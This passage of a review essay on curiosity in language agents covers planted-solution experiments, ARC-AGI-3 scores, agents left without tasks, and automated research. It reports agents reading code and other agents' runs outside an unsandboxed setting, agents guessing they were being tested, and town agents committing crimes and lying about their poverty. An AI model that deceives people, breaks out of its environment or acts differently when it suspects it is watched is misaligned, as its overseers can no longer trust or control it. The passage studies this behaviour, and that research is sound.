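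| PowerPlay | Any task with a computable test, or a chosen subset | Tests that it invents and runs | Being the first to meet three conditions |
| Absolute Zero | Three kinds of puzzle about Python programs | Python | Difficulty for the current solver |
| CompassPlay | Python puzzles or Lean theorems | Python or Lean | Similarity to the effect of reference tasks |

In every case, people wrote the rule in the last column, and the agent generates or selects goals under it. PowerPlay comes closest to an exception because its solver may eventually help search for new tasks, but the three conditions stay the same. When the rule is a language model's judgment, its content comes from the prompt and the training data. This makes it harder to inspect than a formula, but the agent still didn't invent it. A fixed rule also doesn't make the result predictable. Zhao and colleagues call for oversight of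 such systems after one of their models produced worrying reasoning during training.

The systems with the most reliable judges also have the narrowest goals. Python can check what a program prints, but not whether an essay is persuasive. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes how a proposer without such a judge favours tidy, familiar tasks over rarer ones, such as those that involve subtle metaphors. The proposer also can't tell how hard its tasks are, so they may swing between far too easy and far too hard. Learning-progress and difficulty rewards are both calculated from a success rate, which an agent that invents its own writing exercises doesn't have unless it relies on a judge like LMA3's.

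## Are today's language agents curious?

MAGELLAN estimates where it is improving and practises there, but most language agents make no such estimate. A coding or research agent typically tries something, reads the result and tries again, and its developers may call this exploration or even curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that such agents merely sample, and that only systems that investigate should be called curious.

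### Sampling and investigating

A scaffold can vary an agent's behaviour without changing the model's weights. It can raise the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, or generate many answers and keep the best. It can also search a tree of partial solutions, or retrieve documents for the model to read. Amayuelas and colleagues point out that none of these methods updates a model of the environment.

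They compare two agents studying a new material. One generates varied hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context. The other keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for each possible experiment, and runs the most informative one. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely. If both give a 60 percent chance that the material will crack when heated, heating it won't help decide between them. If one gives a 90 percent chance that cooling will lower the material's resistance and the other gives 10 percent, the cooling experiment provides 0.53 bits of information on average, about half of the one bit needed to decide between them.

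Amayuelas and colleagues derive five requirements from earlier research on artificial curiosity, and propose a behavioural test for each of the first four.

| Requirement | What the system must do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how the environment will respond to its actions | The agent predicts a result before acting, and researchers compare the prediction with what happens |
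| Update from interaction | Improve its predictions during the episode because of what it observes | After a controlled set of observations, its error on new cases falls more than that of an agent that didn't see them |
| Act to learn | Choose actions by where it expects its predictions to improve | Among actions about equally useful for the task, it prefers the more informative one, and the preference disappears when researchers remove the intrinsic signal |
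| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned beyond the context window | Its predictions stay accurate after researchers clear its context, but not after they also clear its stored memory |
| Choose what to investigate | Decide for itself what is worth understanding | None |

A system that meets the first four is curious about a subject that someone else has chosen. The fifth applies only to open-ended work.

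The tests need these controls because language models learn so much in training. If its training data described similar programs, an agent may correctly predict that a program will crash without having learned anything from observing this one. In that case, an agent that saw none of the observations would predict the crash equally well, and so would the original agent after losing both its context and its memory.

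Passing the tests would show that an agent behaves as required, but not how it produces that behavior. When an agent's predictions might be hidden inside the model, Amayuelas and colleagues conclude only that nobody has shown that the agent is curious. This conclusion is weaker and easier to defend than their headline claim that current agents don't explore curiously.

### Which systems qualify

Curiosity-Driven Exploration, the bonus for solutions that a model finds improbable, fails the first requirement because it depends on the model's own output, not on how an environment responds. Amayuelas and colleagues raise the same objection to measuring how varied an agent's research ideas are. They accept that varied ideas make an agent more robust, since one may work where another fails, but argue that generating them doesn't teach the agent how the world responds.

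Voyager acts in Minecraft, and its library of programs grows as it plays. But it never scores a prediction about what the game will do, so it can't choose actions that would improve its predictions. Reflexion, an agent that stores reflections on its past failures, doesn't score predictions either. Memory changes how both agents carry out a task, but it doesn't direct them towards what they don't yet understand.

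The AI Scientist generates and tests research hypotheses, and AlphaEvolve evolves programs towards higher scores. Both choose their own subgoals, but people define the problems they work on, so neither meets the fifth requirement. AutoDiscovery comes closer because it chooses which hypotheses to test without a stated research goal, although people supply its datasets.

WorldLLM, which Guillaume Levy and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the clearest example of a system that meets the first four requirements. It keeps hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment responds to actions, and a language model uses them to predict the results. As results come in, the system revises the hypotheses by Bayesian inference, favouring those that made the results more probable. Suppose "seeds grow only if watered" and "seeds grow anywhere" start out equally likely, and a dry seed fails to grow.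 If the first hypothesis gave this result a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.3, the first is now 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75 percent likely.

WorldLLM has no extrinsic reward. In its most successful version, the agent gets a higher reward when WorldLLM's hypotheses predict a result badly, so it tries actions whose results they predict worst. The results then lead to better hypotheses without changing the language model's weights. These hypotheses remain available after the original observations have left the context.

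A version that rewarded learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. The successful version rewards prediction error, so it shares the weakness of Schmidhuber's early agent and would presumably keep flipping a coin if its environment contained one. Amayuelas and colleagues accept prediction error as a sign of where predictions will improve, but in a noisy environment WorldLLM could fail their test of preferring the more informative action. WorldLLM also fails the fifth requirement, because people specified the space its hypotheses come from.

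### Can a fixed model learn?

WorldLLM weakens the argument from fixed weights, because its weights are fixed too. Unlike an ordinary agent, it scores its predictions and uses the scores to choose actions.

Amayuelas and colleagues consider the objection that agents already learn in context. A model's predictions become more accurate as results accumulate, which some researchers describe as implicit Bayesian inference. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that this can meet the first two requirements. They argue that it fails the third because the agent chooses actions to complete its task, not to improve its predictions, and that it fails the fourth because the improvement disappears once the observations leave the context. They add that changing the prompt can't fix either failure.

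That last claim seems too strong. A prompt could tell an agent to list its hypotheses, predict the outcome of each possible experiment, run the most informative one and save its conclusions in a file. An agent that followed these instructions would behave much like the investigator in their example. Whether current models would follow them reliably has to be tested. Amayuelas and colleagues cite one attempt by Eric Elmoznino and colleagues, who trained a policy to maximise the learning progress of a frozen model that learned in context. The method worked only when the agent's actions didn't change the environment.

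Another objection is that reinforcement learning does update the weights. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that these updates usually happen between episodes. Training can give an agent better habits before it starts work, but the agent must also revise its predictions after an unexpected result and act on the revision. They acknowledge that some methods narrow this gap by training a model to learn within an episode or by updating its weights while it acts.

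A third objection is that agents with tools already interact with their environment. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that interaction is necessary but not sufficient. They cite an experiment in which agents found the answer to their task and usually ignored it.

### Agents that ignored the answer

In that experiment, from *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues planted complete solutions in three sets of tasks. In Terminal-Bench, which covers varied command-line work, and SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage things like email and calendars, they added a command whose documentation said it "returns the complete solution to this task". They counted a solution as discovered if the file or command appeared in the agent's context, and as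 used if the agent opened or ran the file or called the command.

On Terminal-Bench, agents discovered the solution in 79 to 81 percent of runs but used it in 37 to 50 percent of all runs. On SWE-Bench, the three main models discovered it in 53 to 98 percent of runs and used it in 6 to 17 percent. The gap was widest in AppWorld, where agents saw the command in more than 90 percent of runs and called it in fewer than 7 percent. One model, gpt-oss-120b, saw it in 97.5 percent of runs and called it in 0.5 percent.

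The Terminal-Bench agents did this badly even though their prompt told them to investigate every file they found. Without any instruction to explore, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23 percent of runs, down from 37 percent. Its use of the solution also rose with more reasoning, from 11 percent at the lowest setting to 37 percent at the highest. Temperature made almost no difference, which fits Amayuelas and colleagues' view that more varied sampling doesn't amount to curiosity.

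Engländer and colleagues report that the settings with the most curiosity also gave the best performance on the original tasks. This held for prompts but not for tools. Adding a file editor to one scaffold nearly halved how often gpt-oss-120b used solutions planted in SWE-Bench, from 16.0 to 8.4 percent. Its success rate still rose from 12.0 to 48.6 percent, so an agent that follows a good routine can do better than one that explores more.

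Training also affected how often agents used the planted command. A version of the model Command A Reasoning trained on AppWorld tasks used it less often than a version trained on more varied command-line tasks. The AppWorld version solved more of the AppWorld tasks on the first try, 44 percent compared with 35 percent, but it had no advantage when both versions had ten tries per task. Engländer and colleagues then tried three ways of training agents to notice unexpected information, including removing files partway through a task and putting them back. None of the three made agents use the solutions more often.

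Engländer and colleagues tested whether the agents were showing appropriate restraint, since a file called solution.sh could well look like a leaked exam answer or a trap. They used a language model to check what agents wrote in the three turns after seeing the solution, and found no case in which an agent avoided it out of suspicion. In the Terminal-Bench runs where gpt-oss-120b ignored the file, it never mentioned the file in 50 percent, mentioned it without planning to look inside in 45 percent, and wrote that it preferred its own approach in 5 percent. Renaming the file to README.md barely changed how often agents opened it. Use of the solution rose to 53 percent when a message prompted the agent to consider whether anything it had just seen was relevant.

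Restraint therefore explains few of these cases, although an agent that mentioned the file and moved on may have had a reason it didn't write down. Opening the file counted as use, so an agent could have read it out of curiosity and still refused to copy the answer. The test could be misleading for a model trained to avoid answer keys, because its honesty would look like a lack of curiosity. A better test would plant something useful that isn't an answer, such as a note about a faulty tool.

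Engländer and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.5, GLM-4.7 and several fine-tuned versions of Command A Reasoning. They didn't test the leading models of April 2026, which were much weaker than those of December.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of games with no stated rules or goals. Each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. It has to work out what its actions do and what completes a level, and then complete it. Later levels combine what the agent learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a model can't rely on having read about keys and doors.

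Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. It reports that people can solve every game, but this doesn't mean that every person can solve all of them.

The score measures how efficiently an agent learns. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, the agent scores

(h/a)²

with a cap that allows slightly more than full credit for beating the baseline. To set the baseline, the Foundation ranks the people who finished the level by the number of actions they took and picks someone near the middle. An agent that needs twice as many actions earns 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many would earn 1 percent. In practice, the Foundation stops an agent after five times the baseline, so the slowest possible success earns 4 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the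 first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, and an agent that finishes four can't score above 10/15.

This makes the scores harder to interpret than success rates. An agent that finished every level with 26 percent more actions than the baseline would score about 63 percent. An agent that played most games perfectly and failed the rest could get the same score.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent on the semi-private games, which the Foundation keeps for testing commercial models. Finishing only the first level of every five-level game at the baseline speed would have earned 6.7 percent. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 percent in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that in September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent with the standard scaffold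 and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's memory features. It took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

The table gives the highest reported scores for some recent models. The standard-scaffold scores for the last three come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the rest come from ARC Prize.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Best score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
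| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100.0% |

### Why memory mattered so much

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how memory affected GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also began deleting the oldest part. If the model had discovered early on that a certain tile reversed its controls, it could lose both its reasoning about the tile and the moves that revealed the effect.

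OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning from turn to turn and continued from a summary when the history grew too long. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent while writing a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on these games.

These results bear on Amayuelas and colleagues' fourth requirement, though their test measures predictions rather than play. With the same weights, an agent explored much more efficiently when it kept its earlier reasoning, which means that much of what it learned about a game must have been in that text. The standard scaffold also lets a model keep notes of its choosing, so some of the remaining gap may come from poor note-taking. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard scaffold but scored slightly lower in the other column, which suggests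 that keeping good notes is partly a separate skill.

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, accepts such memory settings if they are available to all users and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder, he sees "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considers the difference acceptable if they report the settings and costs.

Developers can also build memory into a scaffold outside the provider's interface. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests hypotheses about a game with short batches of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that remain available after its context fills up. It has no separately trained exploration policy, and Frieder didn't train its weights on the test games. Running an open model on a single graphics processor,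 it scored 75.6 percent on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. Its design comes close to that of the investigator Amayuelas and colleagues describe.

A scaffold can also contain the solution to a game. The Foundation released a program that scores 100 percent on all the public games by replaying human moves, without exploring. Researchers' hand-written strategies can have a similar effect. With one such scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one public game but still scored 0 on another. The official leaderboard therefore excludes public games and scaffolds designed for the benchmark. Hidden games prevent this kind of copying, though *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could train a model on large numbers of similar games.

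### Inferring a goal and choosing one

The recent scores show that the best models can explore an unfamiliar game, work out its rules and infer how to win about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down game mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game's state and plan moves. This is good evidence that it predicts its environment and updates those predictions from what it sees. An agent with fixed weights can evidently learn a great deal in context, so "sampling" is a poor description of what these models do in the games.

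But the games can't show whether an agent acts to learn in Amayuelas and colleagues' sense. Their test requires a choice between actions that are equally useful for the task but not equally informative. In the games, finding out what a button does helps the agent win, so an agent interested only in winning would also press it. ARC-AGI-3 also penalizes curiosity beyond what the task needs, because every extra action lowers the score. If the baseline for a level is ten actions, an agent that takes five more to explore an interesting tile unrelated to winning scores 44 percent on that level instead of 100.

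Success in these games also doesn't contradict the results with planted solutions. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to study the screen because it has no other way to find out what to do. Engländer and colleagues' agents already had clear instructions and a familiar way to carry them out, and the unexpected information was outside that routine. A model could be excellent at exploring when it has to work out what to do, and still miss unexpected information when it already has a routine to follow.

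*ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests, and describes an agent deciding what to aim for from "its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". But the official prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The agent has to work out what winning consists of, but the designers have already decided this, so its guess can be right or wrong, and it can check by trying. The first level is easy, and the scaffold shows which level the agent has reached, so the agent gets a sparse but reliable reward each time it completes a level and moves to the next.

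An agent that chooses its own research question has no such answer to uncover. It might notice that two tiles change colour whenever it undoes a move and decide to find out why. It could use experiments to test whether its explanation is correct, but not whether the question was worth asking. An agent could therefore score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and still have no good way of deciding what to investigate.

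## What do language agents do when nobody gives them a task?

The most direct way to learn what agents would choose to investigate is to give them no task and record what they do. Since 2025, several researchers have done this with language agents that had tools and a memory. The agents still had instructions, because a language model writes nothing until a scaffold sends it a prompt, and the wording of that prompt may account for some of the results.

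### A notebook and someone to talk to

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The scaffold started each new cycle by giving the agent its last response. The agent could save and search notes and message a human operator, who replied but did not start conversations. It had no other tools, so it could not run the code it wrote. In the prompt, Szeider described the agent as "an autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration", allowed it to do what it wanted and added "Enjoy!"

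In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent running OpenAI's o3 started with ant colonies. Ants mark good routes with pheromones, and some search algorithms copy this method. The agent proposed a negative pheromone to mark bad routes, wrote out an algorithm, analysed when it would be stable and wrote a program to test it. The agent couldn't run the program, so in the last cycle it traced the code in words and found four bugs.

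In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability. Instead it began by reading its notes about itself, and called the failed prediction an "exciting discovery". In the other seven runs, the agent reflected on its own nature. One running Claude Opus 4.1 started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and moved on to Gödel's theorems and theories of consciousness.

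| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Reflection on its nature | Messages to operator per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |

Three runs per model are too few to establish Szeider's conclusion that some models respond to freedom in the same way every time. A model that chose projects 37 percent of the time would still choose them in all three runs about one time in twenty. Szeider also set the temperature between 0 and 0.2, which makes repeated runs more alike, although Grok 4, which ran at 0, varied the most. He drew the categories from the same 18 runs that he sorted into them, and some cases were borderline, such as a system for simulating emotions that he classed as a project.

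The operator's replies also steered some agents. When the Gemini agent asked what its purpose was, the operator said the point was to see what an agent investigates when it is free to follow its interests. The operator then approved the agent's definition of emergence, which was its first topic, and supplied examples. When the Opus agent compared its conversation with the operator to a game, the operator replied that the game couldn't be infinite "since I'm mortal", and the agent made finitude the theme of its last cycle. All seven projects came from the three models that sent the fewest messages. Conversation may have encouraged introspection, or introspective models may ask more questions.

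The setting probably also affected what the agents did. They had only a notebook and someone to talk to, so there was little to study apart from themselves and what they remembered from training. They also had few ways to misbehave, so it is only mildly reassuring that no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended.

Many of these agents wrote about feeling fascinated or accomplished. Szeider had every model read all 18 histories and rate the agent's experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a person's). GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 gave their own histories a 1, while Gemini and Sonnet gave theirs an average of 8.3. Different models' ratings of the same history ranged from 1 to 9. The agents' statements about their feelings are therefore poor evidence of what they experience, and Szeider attributes the behaviour to training on human text.

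Nachkov and colleagues' much smaller agent, which set itself beginners' programming exercises, had more explicit instructions. Its scaffold required it to propose a task whenever the user hadn't supplied one, and its prompt encouraged it to be curious. The agent looked at the files around it only when given that encouragement, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it adjusted its next choice, but it didn't save the advice and soon lost it. Nachkov and colleagues point out that the model had probably never been trained to generate tasks.

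### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) connected a coding assistant, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a small simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received the position and shape of every object as text, and it could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things. Thirteen agents each spent thirty hours on a separate copy of the island, all starting from the same state. Every hour, the scaffold restored the island and cleared the agent's context. It kept only the agent's files, which included a log of events and a file of knowledge and techniques.

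The agents climbed hills, stacked cubes, drew figures on the ground with them, and invented versions of bowling and basketball. Eight of the thirteen reached the Spire, the island's highest point, but Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform. Instead, it drew a figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. At the start of a session, it read its list of earlier figures and picked something that wasn't on it. This works much like a bonus for rarely visited states, although nobody had programmed one.

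Cloos and colleagues argue that the behaviour shows four signs that scholars have used to recognise play in people and animals. The agents invented unnecessary rules, such as circling a monument by hopping from cube to cube without touching the ground. They returned to old activities in new forms. They used objects in make-believe, as when one agent made a clock face out of cubes and stood on it as the hour hand. They also changed their goals readily. When Agent 9 accidentally threw the ring into the sea, it stopped its throwing experiments and built a heart out of cubes as a memorial to the ring.

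Agents had to judge their own success, with mixed results. Agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two cubes, and the program reported ten catches in a row for each cube. The agent recorded this as a breakthrough and built a monument to it. It then tried fifty cycles, and the program reported that all fifty had succeeded in 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down, so the agent realised that it had mostly been grabbing each cube again just after letting go. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. The agent made this check without being asked, but by then it had already saved the first false result in its memory.

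Other models played less. Cloos and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 score transcripts for the four signs, with the models' names removed. Over ten hours, agents running Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as agents running the smaller Haiku 4.5, with Sonnet 4.5 in between. The score adds up episodes, so an agent that does more also scores higher. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 spent thirty hours on the island and did a much narrower range of activities. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and the GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files than the Claude agents did.

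### Learning without a task

To test whether the thirteen experienced agents had learned anything useful, Cloos and colleagues gave them four tasks they had not been told to prepare for, with an hour for each. They compared the results with those of thirteen new agents that had the same model and instructions but empty memory files. The model's weights never changed, so any advantage had to come from the experienced agents' notes.

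The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the new ones. In another task, agents had to build as many five-cube towers as possible. The island starts with enough cubes for two, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the 13 new agents. When the task was to throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing any platform, three experienced agents and more than half of the new ones failed. The experienced agents did no better at building the tallest possible tower, perhaps because an agent can learn to do that within the hour.

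Thirty hours on the island clearly helped with three of the tasks. However, no agents spent those thirty hours practising assigned tasks or moving at random, so the experiment can't show whether free play taught the agents more than some other use of the time would have.

Editing the notes gave more direct evidence of how the agents learned. Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of one technique from an agent's files, then ran the edited and original versions five times on each task. Without its notes on making cubes with the rock, Agent 2 built two towers on average instead of six, but did about as well as before on the other tasks. Without its notes on jumping before throwing, Agent 1 took 19 minutes to land a cube on the Spire instead of 60 seconds. But it got more objects onto the Spire in the other task, apparently because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which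 is slower but more reliable.

GPT-5.5 wrote the island's code and added a rule the researchers hadn't asked for, that a thrown object keeps some of the thrower's velocity. The researchers didn't know that jumping before a throw would help, but six agents discovered it. In Agent 9's notes, the same gentle upward throw reached a height of 8.8 units from the ground and 25.6 when the agent was rising in a jump. The agent predicted that a throw made while falling would reach a lower height than one from the ground, tried it, and measured 8.1. It had made a prediction, chosen an action that could refute it, and saved the result, which is much of what Amayuelas and colleagues ask of a curious agent.

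### False beliefs in memory

In the tallest-tower task, two experienced agents stacked only four cubes, fewer than any of the new agents. Agent 7 had wrongly noted that placing cubes didn't stack them reliably and that it should throw them into position. When Cloos and colleagues erased this note, the agent built significantly taller towers.

Agent 12, which spent its time drawing, was limited in everything else it did by a false belief that jumping lifted it only about 0.02 units. Its notes marked this claim as "verified" and included advice not to waste time on climbing. Other agents climbed by jumping and moving at the same time. An agent with no memory would have tried jumping again, but Agent 12 followed its own advice and stopped trying the one thing that could have corrected its belief.

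The instructions for the knowledge file were meant to address this problem. Agents were supposed to distinguish what they had verified from what they suspected, and to rewrite any belief that turned out to be false. But an agent can follow these rules and still reach a false conclusion if its test was poor. After comparing measurements that weren't comparable, one agent concluded that the ring flew farther because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation has no aerodynamics. Cloos and colleagues suggest letting agents share their notes, since different agents made different mistakes. Sharing could also spread the errors, so it would help only if agents tested one another's claims.

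All three edited agents were hand-picked, and the five runs of each version started from the same notes. The results show that particular notes can help or harm an agent, but not how often agents write down harmful ones.

### What the island's prompts contained

Cloos and colleagues' prompts named no activity, but they weren't neutral. A personality file described the agent as someone who loves exploring and included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." Whenever the agent ended its turn, the scaffold replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The knowledge file's template called for hypotheses and what would confirm or refute them, which may have prompted some of the experiments.

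To test the effect of the personality file, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without it, using a system prompt that contained little more than the location of the workspace and the island. The range of activities did not clearly differ, so Opus 4.7 probably did not need the file to play, although a test with five agents could miss a moderate effect. The file was not sufficient for other models, since GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had it too and did much less. Those two models also ran in different coding assistants with their own default prompts, which may partly explain why they did less.

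The shorter prompt left other influences in place, including the memory templates, the request to continue, and an island full of things to climb and throw.

Agents may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. In early runs without a sandbox (a barrier that blocks a program's access to other files and networks), some agents read the island's source code or found other agents' runs and interacted with them. Others worked out from the names of nearby folders that they were in an experiment, and wrote notes about what it might be testing. The sandbox hid these clues, but the full prompt still opened with "You are a being living in your world", which presumably suggests an experiment to a model trained on text about many experiments.

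### Societies that had goals

In May 2026, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues published *Emergence World*, the primary report of a study that put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. Four towns ran on one model each, and the fifth ran on a mixture. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* brought the study to a wide audience in September, and Yetman's *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (2026) described what appears to be the same study in November.

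These agents had many goals. Each had a role with a guiding aim, which the researchers called its north star. The "conflict mediator" was to manufacture conflict, by physical confrontation if necessary, and the "intel specialist" was to turn information into leverage and take what it could. All the agents had an energy level that fell constantly and cost credits to recharge, and they were warned "YOU WILL DIE if it reaches 0%". They also needed influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to get it, then reminded them that violence was a crime. Under the heading "BIAS TOWARD ACTION", the prompt warned that idle talk would use up energy. The description of the arson tool called arson an extreme crime and said to use the tool "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

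The table combines crime counts from Emergence AI's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, with figures from Akkil and colleagues. Crimes are punches, thefts and arson. The last column counts confirmed cases in which an agent falsely claimed to be short of credits, usually to beg for more.

| Model in the town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end (of 10) | False claims of poverty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
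| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture | 352 | 3 | 7 |

Grok's town died out within about four days and GPT-5-mini's within seven, so their agents had less time to commit crimes or lie. The company's crime count for the mixed town is also higher than the 237 in Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by agent.

The prompts and rules were the same in every town, so the models must have contributed to the differences. But the models differed in how they handled conflicting instructions to survive, gain influence, play a character and obey the law. An agent that punches someone after reading that punching brings influence hasn't invented a goal. Akkil and colleagues describe the crime tools as a way to create moral dilemmas, which are reasonable to study, but doing so is different from leaving agents without a task.

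The peaceful results need the same caution. Fortune (2026) described the Claude town as "a largely stable democratic society with zero crime". But the town also had the most confirmed lies, and 98 percent of its votes were in favour. On the first day, its agents passed a law requiring public research claims to be testable. But the constitution they started with already called for proof of any claimed discovery, and their prompt described scientific exploration as "the richest calling" in the town.

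The agents' behaviour also depended on which other agents lived in their town. Crimes made up 4.6 percent of the Grok agents' actions in their own town, but 0.4 percent in the mixed one. In the mixed town, an agent burned down the home of a Claude agent whose role was to take risks. The Claude agent then threatened that agent and stole from it twice. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times with broadly similar outcomes, but they report figures from one run of each and make no causal claims about the models.

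### Motivation, habit or compliance

Compliance with the prompt largely explains why the untasked agents kept going. The island agents often ended their turns and waited for another message. Even with the automatic replies, they became less active after a few hours and fell into idle loops, so Cloos and colleagues reset them every hour. Some agents answered several requests to continue with only a dot. These studies provide no evidence that an agent would work for thirty hours unless something kept restarting it.

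But a request to continue doesn't determine what an agent does next. An agent could comply by walking back and forth or tidying its files for thirty hours. Opus 4.7 instead drew constellations and measured the height of its throws, both with and without the personality file.

Training explains much of this content. Basketball, Christmas trees and memorials come from human culture, just as the small agent's calculators and password generators came from programming courses. Cloos and colleagues object that memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the agents learned things about an unfamiliar world that later helped them. This is good evidence that the agents learned, but it doesn't show where their choice of activity came from. An agent can get the idea of basketball from its training and still learn how cubes fly on this island by throwing them through a ring.

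The objects and actions available to an agent also seem to affect what it does. In Szeider's study, Claude Opus 4.1 spent all three runs reflecting on itself. Opus 4.7, a later model in the same family, had a body and objects to handle, and it mostly built and explored. The prompts also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to treat either behaviour as a fixed trait of the model.

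None of these agents had an intrinsic reward in the engineering sense, because no part of the scaffold computed a score for novelty or learning. A habit from training might still work as a motive in a looser sense if it guided the agent's choices in many settings and the agent gave up something else to follow it. Agent 12's 25 drawings don't clearly show such a motive, because each session began with its notes on earlier drawings and the agent may only have been continuing a pattern in its context.

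Researchers could test for such a motive by removing the notes and seeing whether the agent takes up the same activity again, or by seeing whether it continues the activity when doing so means losing something it otherwise tries to keep. They could also replace "Please don't stop" with permission to stop at any time, and count how many agents continue.

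## How can an agent choose its own research questions?

The island agents asked questions about cubes and throws that mattered to nobody else. An agent that does research for other people has to find questions whose answers those people would want, usually before it can know the answers. Amayuelas and colleagues divide research into answering given questions and coming up with good ones, and observe that developers have mostly worked on answering given questions.

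### How much of the question people supply

Users of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, give it a problem and a way to score solutions. A language model rewrites the best programs so far, and the system keeps versions that score higher. AlphaEvolve finds ways to improve solutions, but only by the measure the user chose.

The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, has more freedom. People choose the research area, and the system proposes ideas, writes and runs code to test them, and writes up the results as a paper. It chooses among ideas using a language model's assessment of how novel or interesting they are, much as OMNI does for tasks. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) object in *AUTODISCOVERY* that an automated imitation of scientists' judgment is unreliable, because scientists often disagree about what is interesting.

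AutoDiscovery starts with a dataset, a description of it and a budget of experiments, but no research question. Suppose someone has measurements of freshwater fish. AlphaEvolve could search for a program that predicts a fish's size, but only after a person had chosen prediction error as the measure to reduce. AutoDiscovery would choose for itself whether to study size, diet or habitat. It could only investigate what had been measured, so whoever collected the data would already have ruled out most questions.

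### Measuring a change of belief

AutoDiscovery looks for hypotheses with high Bayesian surprise, or information gain, and the observer whose beliefs change is the language model itself. For each hypothesis, the system goes through these steps:

1. The model proposes an experiment on the data and a hypothesis about how it will turn out.
2. The system asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it any results. The answers vary because the system samples them at a temperature of 0.7.
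3. The model writes Python code for the experiment and runs it, with up to six attempts to get the code working. It then checks whether the results can settle the hypothesis.
4. The system asks the same question again, this time with the results in the prompt.
5. It compares the two sets of answers.

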